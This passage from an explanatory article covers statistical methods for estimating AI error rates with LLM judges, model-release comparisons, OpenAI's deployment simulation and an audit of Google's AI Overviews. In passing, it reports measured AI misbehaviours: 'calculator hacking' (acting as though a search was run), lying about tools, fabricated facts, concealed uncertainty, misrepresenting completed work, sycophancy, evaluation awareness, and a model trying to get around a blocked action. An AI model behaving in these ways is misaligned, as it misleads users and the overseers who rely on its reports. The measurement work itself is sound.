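Another approach is to have people label a random sample of traffic. If they label 400 answers and find that 6% are hallucinated, the margin of error is 2.3 percentage points without using the judge. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to reduce that margin by adding the judge's verdicts on a much larger sample.

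Suppose that people find 28 hallucinated answers among the 400, or 7.0%, while the judge flags 42 of the same answers, or 10.5%. On these answers the judge's rate is 3.5 points too high. On 10,000 other random answers it reports 9.5%. PPI subtracts the 3.5 points and gives 6.0%. In symbols, if $\bar y$ is the human rate on the 400 answers, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the judge's rate on the same answers and $\hat p$ is its rate on the larger sample,

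$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - (\hat p_{\text{cal}} - \bar y).$$

This never requires separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. But it applies the judge's evidence in full, even when the judge is poor. PPI++, a later version, adds a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{cal}}).$$

It starts from the human rate $\bar y$, here 7.0%. It then asks whether the 400 answers were unusual by comparing the judge's rate on them ($\hat p_{\text{cal}}$, 10.5%) with its rate on the larger sample ($\hat p$, 9.5%). The judge flagged one point more in the small sample, which suggests that it happened to contain slightly too many bad answers. With $\lambda = 1$, PPI++ takes off the whole point and is the same as PPI. With $\lambda = 0$, it ignores the judge. The weight that minimises the variance is

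$$\lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(y,\hat y)}{\text{Var}(\hat y)},$$

where $y$ and $\hat y$ are the human and judge labels for an answer (1 if hallucinated, 0 if sound), $m$ is the number of human-labelled answers and $n$ is the number in the larger sample. For the invented judge the weight is about 0.47, so the estimate is 6.5%.

The table compares the methods' expected margins. Every method uses the same 400 random human labels, and all except the human-only estimate also use the same 10,000 judged answers.

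| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.1 |
| PPI | 2.4 |
| PPI++ | 1.9 |

Two of the three corrections, Rogan–Gladen and PPI, do worse than the human labels alone. Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence about the hallucination rate. PPI does slightly worse than the labels alone because the judge is wrong on 5.9% of answers, almost as many as are hallucinated, so the correction is about as noisy as the quantity it is meant to estimate. PPI++ does better because it gives the judge only about half weight. Its margin of error is the same as about 620 human labels would give, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 220 extra labels. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would hardly reduce the margin further. With a judge that had 99% specificity, the 400 labels would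 give the same margin as about 1,070 labels alone.

The gain from PPI++ depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's labels and human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a value of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The invented judge has a $\rho^2$ of 0.37, even though it is right on 94% of answers. Arawjo's software doesn't report results from fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for a rate of 6%, since 15 random answers would contain about one hallucination.

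In Arawjo's simulations of numeric scores, tests run directly on the judge's scores often produced the most false findings when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a consistent judge makes a small, steady bias look statistically significant. High agreement therefore doesn't justify skipping the correction.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight does at least as well as any standard method using the same data. In their simulations of 2,000 answers, with 1%, 5% or 10% labelled by people, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge had 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times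 as wide as PPI++ intervals.

Chen and colleagues then estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers. They used the human votes on a random tenth of 414 to 494 comparisons as the calibration set. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. By the usual formula, those 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges, whose $J$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added no precision.

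Lee and colleagues estimated the accuracy of seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found that a Rogan–Gladen estimate using any of them would have been no more precise than a direct human estimate from the same labels. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest to beating the direct estimate. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to do so. The invented judge would need a specificity of about 97.4%, instead of 95%, to meet the same standard.

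### When the traffic or the model changes

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen, while Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++. They disagree because they assume different calibration sets. Chen and colleagues assume that people label a random sample of the traffic the judge reads. Lee and colleagues allow for a calibration set collected earlier or elsewhere, with a different share of hallucinated answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on that set as on the live traffic.

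Suppose the operator calibrated its judge in October, when the true rate was 6%, and reuses those labels in November. In one scenario, the assistant gets worse and the judge stays the same. In the other, the assistant's rate stays the same, but users ask about newer subjects and the judge's specificity falls to 92%.

| | Assistant gets worse | Judge gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 12.0% | 6.0% |
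| Judge's raw rate | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| PPI | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| PPI++ | 8.1% | 7.3% |

Rogan–Gladen is exactly right in the first case and the worst of the three corrections in the second. PPI assumes the judge's average error stays the same, but it changes in both cases. PPI++ is pulled towards October's human rate, so it misses most of a real deterioration. Lee and colleagues tested only the first kind of change. Their simulation held test accuracy at 50% and varied calibration accuracy from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

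Researchers often assume, without testing it, that a judge's error rates on the calibration set also hold for the data being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on 164 calibration pairs, and the researchers used these figures to correct rates among 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs in which people had written both comments, but the calibration set did not. The paper calls the assumption plausible but untested.

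A change of model can be worse than a change of traffic, because the judge may spot one model's mistakes more easily than another's. Fiedler tested this on biology and mathematics exam questions, using Mistral Large to judge answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, against 0.38 on Qwen's. A Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared calibration made the error much larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49.

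Calibrating each model separately removed the confident error, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate calibrations correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true lead of 4.8.

When the models share a calibration set, PPI++ is as sensitive to a small $J$ as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the judge has the same error rates on two models, their apparent rates differ by $J$ times the difference in their true rates. PPI++ then recovers the true difference only when $\lambda = 1/J$, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

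Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. These figures gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats the figures as warning signs, but doesn't take the absence of a warning as proof that the judge is reliable.

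The judge can also change, for instance when its developer updates it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled answers and rescoring them with the current judge at regular intervals. The answers and labels never change, so a shift in the scores must come from the judge. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change of judge in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the assistant. It also correctly attributed the effect of a stricter judging prompt in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, repeating a standard significance test as each new result arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

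Such a fixed set can't show how the judge performs on new kinds of answers. When specificity fell in November, the judge would have scored the old answers exactly as before. Only fresh human labels on a random sample of November's traffic would reveal the problem, and PPI++ also requires those labels.

### Bounds and thresholds

An operator may not know the judge's exact error rates but may be fairly sure of the range they fall in. If the invented judge's sensitivity is between 70% and 90% and its specificity is between 94% and 96%, an apparent rate of 9.5% implies a true rate between 4.2% and 8.3%. The two-point range in specificity adds more uncertainty than the 20-point range in sensitivity. Varying only specificity, with sensitivity fixed at 80%, gives a true rate between 4.7% and 7.2%, while varying only sensitivity, with specificity fixed at 95%, gives one between 5.3% and 6.9%.

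Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit the range of possible judge error rates to make estimates more stable when human labels are scarce. Their method estimates the true rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate by finding the values that make the observed human and judge labels most probable. The judge's error rates must fall within 75% intervals calculated from the human-labelled answers. On data about toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which corresponds to a typical error about 5% smaller. A version that estimates the judge's errors separately for different levels of its confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, which corresponds to a typical error about 16% smaller.

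If the bounds are wrong, the estimate is biased, and more data doesn't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, most of this bias comes from errors in the false-alarm rate. At a true failure rate of 6%, a one-point mistake in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate about 16 times as much as a one-point mistake in sensitivity. Their mathematical results cover only error rates fixed in advance at single values. The method they tested derives intervals from the same labels that it then uses for the estimate, so the evidence for it is experimental.

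Sometimes the operator only needs to know whether the true rate is below a limit, such as 10%. At a true rate of 10%, the invented judge would give an apparent rate of 12.5%, so the operator should compare the apparent rate with 12.5%, not 10%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower threshold than 12.5% to allow for uncertainty in both the judged sample and the judge's error rates. With 400 random human labels, 10,000 judged answers and a 5% risk of passing an assistant that is exactly at the limit, the threshold is about 10.3%.

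The invented assistant, with a true rate of 6%, would pass this test about 72% of the time. It would pass a test using only the 400 human labels about 90% of the time. If the operator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would rise to 12.0% and the assistant would almost always pass. Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for this loss, which comes from having to estimate the judge's error rates.

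In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, their judge-based test beat human labels alone only when the judge was good enough. Tests based on PPI were usually more powerful than theirs, especially with poor judges. They accept the lower power because their method shows the judge's error rates, which helps an operator choose between judges. They describe the 5% risk as guaranteed in finite samples, but their proof allows an extra error that disappears only as the samples grow. They also warn that the approximation may fail when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare.

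### A judge that reports nothing

A judge's rate can be corrected only if the judge flags bad answers more often than good ones. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic check that did not meet this condition. A language model judged conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring patterns of defects, and the check caught two of them (22%, with an interval of 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the check reported no failures, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

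No correction can recover the true rate when the judge's flagged rate is $p = 0$. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives zero or a negative number for any judge that is better than chance. If the judge never flags anything, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula divides zero by zero. PPI and PPI++ return only the rate that people found in the calibration sample.

The main cause was the check that decided whether a conversation passed, rather than the judge failing to notice the defects. The check ignored the judge's scores for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice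 because it had no better category. It also filed problems under brand voice in a scenario where a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway.

The "one in five" in the title counts patterns of defects rather than individual answers, so an operator could not use it as the sensitivity in the formula. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure specificity. As an illustration, they assume it is between 95% and 100% and calculate that an apparent rate of 10% would mean a true rate between 29% and 56%. The conversations came from a test program that favoured difficult, multi-step orders, so the check would probably catch a larger share of defects in ordinary traffic.

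The judge's notes could still be useful because they vary between conversations. They appeared in 57% of conversations, while the check returned zero for every one. If people labelled a random sample of conversations, the operator could measure how well the notes predict real defects and use them, instead of the pass-or-fail result, as the judge's verdict in PPI++.

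## How can two model versions be compared on live traffic?

To find out whether a new model makes fewer errors than the old one, an operator can compare error rates before and after the release, give the two models to different users at the same time, or have both models answer the same stored messages. These designs hold different things constant, so their results can differ even if every count is accurate.

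### Before and after a release

Comparing the month before a release with the month after takes the least extra work, because the operator can use the samples it already collects. The product and most of the users stay the same, but the questions and the time of year change. In the earlier example, a shift from requests for writing to requests for information raised the error rate from 6.1% to 7.0% with no change of model. Operators also tend to change other things around a release, such as the system prompt.

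In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this drift in ChatGPT using weekly rates of various unwanted behaviours. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in place than it changed from that model to the next. The change between models was larger for only about a quarter of behaviours. Updates to the system prompt may account for some of the variation, but an operator comparing its own figures from before and after a model change would have the same problem.

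If some users stay on the old model, the operator can subtract the change in their error rate from the change among users who switched. For example, if the error rate falls by 1.0 point among users who switched and by 0.4 points among those who didn't, the new model's estimated effect is a fall of 0.6 points. This assumes that both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount if nobody had switched.

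The judge may also change between the two months. If an update raises the hypothetical judge's specificity from 95% to 97%, the apparent rate drops from 9.5% to 7.6%, even though the assistant makes as many errors as before. The operator should store the answers as well as the scores, and have the same version of the judge mark both months. A judge that searches the web also needs the date of each answer, or it may mark a correct October answer as false because the facts changed in November.

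### A random split of users

In a randomised comparison, often called an A/B test, users are randomly assigned to the old or new model. The news and the season then affect both groups equally, and the same judge can mark all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Assigning users is better than assigning single messages, because otherwise both models would write parts of the same conversation and one could repeat the other's mistakes. The margin of error then has to account for multiple answers coming from the same user.

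Users may still ask different questions depending on which model they have. Suppose the old model has the error rates from the earlier sampling example: 24% on medicine and law, which make up 10% of its answers, and 4% on the rest. The new model gets 18% and 3% wrong, which would give an overall error rate of 4.5% on the same questions. But its users come to trust it, and medicine and law grow to 20% of what they ask. The new model's live error rate is then 6.0%, the same as the old one's, even though it is more accurate on both kinds of question.

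Splitting traffic also exposes real users to a model whose faults are not yet known, and detecting rare errors requires large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 268 to 322 cases per 100,000 answers, an operator needs about 155,000 independent answers from each group.

OpenAI has published offline and live results for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. In early A/B tests, its prevalence fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the model might have improved offline partly by learning the test. The live result makes that less likely, though OpenAI called it preliminary.

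### Replay and paired answers

In a replay, each model writes the next reply to the same stored conversations, so the questions are identical and no user sees the new model's answers. Suppose the invented operator replays 1,000 messages and checks both replies perfectly:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 925 | 15 |
| **Old model wrong** | 30 | 30 |

The old model is wrong 60 times and the new one 45 times, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. Only the 45 messages on which one model was right and the other wrong contribute to that difference. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts of disagreements (30 and 15) and $n$ is the number of messages, the standard error of the difference is

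$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.0067.$$

The error rate fell by 1.5 points, plus or minus 1.3. If the same two error rates had come from separate samples of 1,000 messages each, the margin would have been 2.0 points, and the operator could not have ruled out that the models were equally good. Separate samples would need about 2,200 messages per model to match the paired margin.

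Pairing helps because both models got the same 30 messages wrong. These are presumably hard questions, and in separate samples one model might receive more of them by chance. If the models' errors overlapped only by coincidence, they would share about three, and pairing would not help.

A replay can't show how users would react to the new model. In the example with medicine and law, it would measure the fall to 4.5% but not the change in what people ask. The new model also writes only a single reply, and the turns before it come from conversations with the old model.

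Tools are another difficulty, since web pages change and an unreleased model shouldn't be allowed to delete real files. For coding agents, OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. In a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, even if no task produced a flag for both models. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and such awareness may improve a model's behaviour. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol, a reduction similar to the one across all tasks.

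### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI reported how well replays had predicted the behaviour of released models. In its method, called deployment simulation, the new model answers a random sample of user messages from recent traffic, and GPT-5 Thinking checks each reply for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. After the release, the same model labels the new model's real answers. The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 Thinking and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It left out temporary chats, enterprise and API traffic, and conversations with attached files.

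Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 Thinking on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before the release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures forecast errors as ratios because the rates range from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000 replies. The multiplicative error is the larger of the forecast and the real rate divided by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. The paper reports a median error of 1.5 and says errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the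 model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, an error of 21.

Reusing GPT-5.2's real rates would have done about as well as the simulation. The median error, calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, is about 1.5 for both methods. The simulation was wrong by more than a factor of two in five categories and the old rates in seven, but the old rates' worst error was only about 5. On the registered measure, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the test did not support the claim that it beats the old rates ($p = 0.66$).

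OpenAI puts more weight on the categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of these 11 categories, and in 3 of the other 9. But this split favours the simulation, because the error from reusing an old rate is exactly the size of the change. The categories that changed most are therefore the ones where the old rate did worst, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be.

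The evidence is stronger for predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, which an old rate alone can't do. Williams and colleagues studied disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, over three releases. Where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation was right 20 times and the tests 16 times.

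To find the source of the errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. Because the questions were the same, any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production system, the worst error would have been about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, but these models were fairly similar, and a model with very different abilities might change users' behaviour more.

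Comparing one simulation with another removes some of this error. A simulation of GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, which would suggest a large improvement if compared with GPT-5.2's real rate, but almost no change if compared with its simulated rate. GPT-5.4's real rate was slightly higher than GPT-5.2's, at 63.4. For this reason, OpenAI compares simulations with each other in its GPT-5.6 card. It also reports there that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

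### The "fabricated facts" category

Of the 20 categories, "fabricated facts" sounds most like hallucination, but it covers only replies that present something as true when the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning before the reply) indicates otherwise. Other factual errors don't count. The judge flagged 0.32% of GPT-5.4's real replies, whereas 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers in the August 2025 test had a major factual error. The models and tests differ, but the category probably misses most factual errors.

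Two related categories are "conceals uncertainty" and "lying about tools", which includes inventing search results and is close to making an ungrounded claim. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |

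For fabricated facts, the simulation's forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, while the old rate was off by a factor of 1.2. For lying about tools, the forecast was nearly exact, while the old rate was off by a factor of 3. These two categories largely determine the overall result because the registered measure gives more weight to common behaviours. On average, the simulation did worse than the old rates. Excluding fabricated facts would have reversed that result, and excluding lying about tools would have widened the gap.

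Because of a copying error, the team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a poor forecast. Correcting this one category was enough to turn the simulation's small average lead into a small deficit.

De-identification may distort the category further. OpenAI found more fabricated facts in its simulation of GPT-5.5 than in that of GPT-5.4, but warned that removing personal details might cause false positives, perhaps more for one model than the other. For example, if a user asks for a letter and the software has deleted the recipient's name, one model might leave a blank while the other makes up a name.

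Even a small difference of this kind would distort the comparison. Suppose both models actually fabricate facts in 300 of 100,000 replies, and de-identification leaves a gap in 5% of messages. If the old model fills 1% of the gaps with an invention and the new one fills 4%, the measured rates are 350 and 500 per 100,000. The new model looks 43% worse because of a problem that users never encounter. Pairing doesn't help, since both models receive the same damaged message. An operator could check for this by comparing the models only on messages from which the software removed nothing.

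The judge is also less precise in this category, meaning that a smaller share of its flags are correct. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives this as one reason not to be very concerned about the increases it found. If precision were 60%, about 129 of the 322 flags for GPT-5.4 would be false, more than twice the rise of 55 from GPT-5.2. Misjudging one model's replies slightly more often than the other's could therefore create an apparent rise or hide a real one. Low precision doesn't make a real increase less likely, but it is a reason to have people read a few hundred flagged replies from each model.

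### Testing many categories at once

OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, to decide which differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were real. It treated a difference as significant if one that large would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for the number of tests.

If an operator tests 20 categories at this threshold and nothing has changed, it can expect $20 \times 0.1 = 2$ false alarms. The chance of at least one is $1-0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$ if the tests are independent. The true figures are somewhat lower because Fisher's test is conservative when counts are small. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.5% per category. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 10%, but misses more real changes.

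OpenAI reported four significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, while three other problems became less common: bad responses on mental health (down about 40%), misrepresenting completed work (down about 30%) and concealing uncertainty (down 10%). If OpenAI ran about 20 tests, as many as two of these changes could be due to chance, and the results don't show which.

A loose threshold is reasonable for warnings, because missing a new fault is usually worse than investigating a false alarm. It is harder to justify for announcing improvements, and three of the four significant changes were improvements. An operator could check these results by replaying fresh conversations from only the categories with significant changes. About one false alarm in ten would pass the same test again, and only about one in twenty would pass in the same direction.

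### Scores from different system cards

Scores from different system cards may not be comparable, even when the tests have the same name. In April 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.981 on simulated conversations about mental health, meaning that 98.1% of its messages complied with policy. The July card lists the same model at 0.820 on a test with the same name, while the scores for three older models are unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.991, which is a small improvement over GPT-5.5's April score, but compared with the July score, it cuts violations from 18% to about 1%.

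The July card says its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions, so GPT-5.5 may have changed. The tests change too. The September card for GPT-6 Astra reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of trials. An appendix added later that month gives 7.3% for the same model on a slightly updated version of the test. OpenAI also increased the categories it tracks in coding replays from 6 to 11. Comparing models within one table is safer, because OpenAI has normally run them through the same version of the test.

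### Replays with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. It was gathered in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

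*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to separate common faults from rare ones, but far too low to show that a new model makes a quarter fewer errors. The replay also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to production, although the old conversations could not have contained it.

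WildChat worked worst for the behaviours closest to hallucination. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories, including fabricated facts, lying about tools and concealed uncertainty. The researchers linked these six categories to tool use and longer tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contains few such tasks.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either, and the definition of fabricated facts depends on it. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the chain of thought from the judge, the average error across the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outsider with WildChat would do better to check the replies for factual errors, which doesn't require seeing the model's reasoning.

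## What can outsiders learn by querying a live system?

A newspaper, regulator or university auditing an assistant usually has no access to the logs and can only send questions to the product and record the answers. Unlike a benchmark run through an API, this tests the product people use. But the auditor has to invent or borrow the questions and doesn't know how often users ask similar ones, so it can't weight the results by real use.

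Auditors get their queries from several sources. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, built queries from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used 55,393 queries from Google's public lists of trending searches. WildChat can partly replace a chatbot's logs, but it contains chats rather than searches.

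### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that Google puts above its search results. The New York Times asked the AI startup Oumi to test them on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Oumi ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved AI Overviews from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3.

Oumi's software typed each question into Google and tried again several times if no overview appeared. It took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and downloaded the cited pages. Google's citations often link to a particular passage, which the software extracted. GPT-5 then compared the overview's answer with SimpleQA's key, and HallOumi++, an unreleased Oumi model, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

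The Times published the results in April 2026, and the Miami Herald reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* The table combines the article's figures with those in Oumi's account. The 54% is calculated from the two figures above it.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
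| Overviews both correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |
| Claims that the cited sources support | not given | 67% |

Out of 100 overviews in February, 39 were correct and fully supported, 52 were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9 were wrong. A journalist could truthfully report that nine in ten overviews are right, that a third of their claims have no support, or that six in ten overviews fail a basic test of trustworthiness. The Decoder used the first figure in its headline, *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Oumi's own title gave the share of untrustworthy overviews as 50%, although it was 61% by Oumi's definition.

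The 91% covers only the answer to the question. If the question is when a museum opened, an overview that gives the right year but the wrong founder counts as correct, so the audit doesn't measure how many of the other claims are false.

The change in the error rate between the two rounds is better evidence than the rate in either round, because both rounds used the same questions. Even with only 1,000 overviews in each round, a fall from 15% to 9% would be well outside the margin of error of about 3 points. But Google may have changed more than the model in those four months.

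### Hard questions and a faulty key

Google's spokesperson told the Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Both objections have some merit.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark that includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. That makes the questions hard for a model working from memory, but not necessarily for one that can search, because two people had already found each answer on the web. Real searches also include much that SimpleQA leaves out, such as questions about recent events, because every answer had to be available by the end of 2023. The Times describes a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google's overview stated that there were no credible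 reports of his death, directly above a news story about it. The benchmark could therefore overstate or understate the error rate in ordinary searches.

Its mix of subjects is also odd. About a third of the answers are dates, and 119 questions (2.7%) ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. If the overviews got all of these questions wrong, those errors would account for almost a third of the 9% error rate.

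OpenAI checked the answer key by having a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and 28 of the resulting disagreements exposed a real fault, such as an ambiguous question or sources that contradict each other. Suppose 3% of the key is faulty. If the overviews answered all of those questions correctly but were marked wrong, their true error rate would be about 6%. If they repeated the key's mistakes and were marked right, it would be about 12%. Faults in the key could therefore explain part of the 9%, but not all of it.

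Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions that its own researchers selected from the original. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, removed questions that shared a source page, near-duplicates, questions from sites that restrict AI crawlers, and questions from over-represented categories. They then corrected or dropped questions whose sources conflicted, which left 1,073. To keep the test difficult, they discarded 73 that all the leading models they tried could answer. The answer key is better, but the questions are no closer to ordinary searches, so Google's other objection also applies to its own benchmark.

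Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores differ by only about 3% between the two sets. This doesn't show that the faults are harmless, because the effects of different changes to a set can largely cancel out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as Haas and colleagues resolved conflicts and allowed a range for numerical answers, then fell to 55.6 when they removed the easy questions. Those scores are also for models without search, while Haas and colleagues found that models with tools scored almost perfectly. Oumi could easily test Google's objection by rescoring the overviews it already has for those 1,000 questions against the corrected key.

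### Missing overviews

The 4,326 in the Times's article is the number of searches, not overviews. Oumi dropped questions for which no overview appeared after several tries. It also dropped overviews unless every citation pointed to a passage the software could find. In its account, Oumi doesn't say how many overviews remained.

Many may have dropped out. The Times mentions 5,380 cited sources, or about 1.2 per search, whereas Xu and colleagues found a median of eight per overview. But overviews about obscure facts may cite fewer pages, or each source may have been counted only once.

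Discarding overviews can bias their measured error rate, but leaving out questions that produced no overview does not. If a quarter of all overviews were discarded because their citations were unreadable, and 15% of those were wrong, the overall error rate would be 10.5% instead of the 9% measured on the rest. The discarded overviews could equally be more accurate than the rest, which would make the overall rate lower than 9%.

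### How much a check of 25 overviews can show

People at Oumi checked HallOumi++ by hand on 25 accurate overviews. They report 0% false positives, which presumably means the judge never flagged a supported claim, and about 3% false negatives. If all 25 overviews were sound, the earlier calculation for rare errors, $(1-p)^{25} = 0.05$, gives an upper bound of about 11% on the judge's false-positive rate $p$, so the check can't rule out a rate of 5% or 10%.

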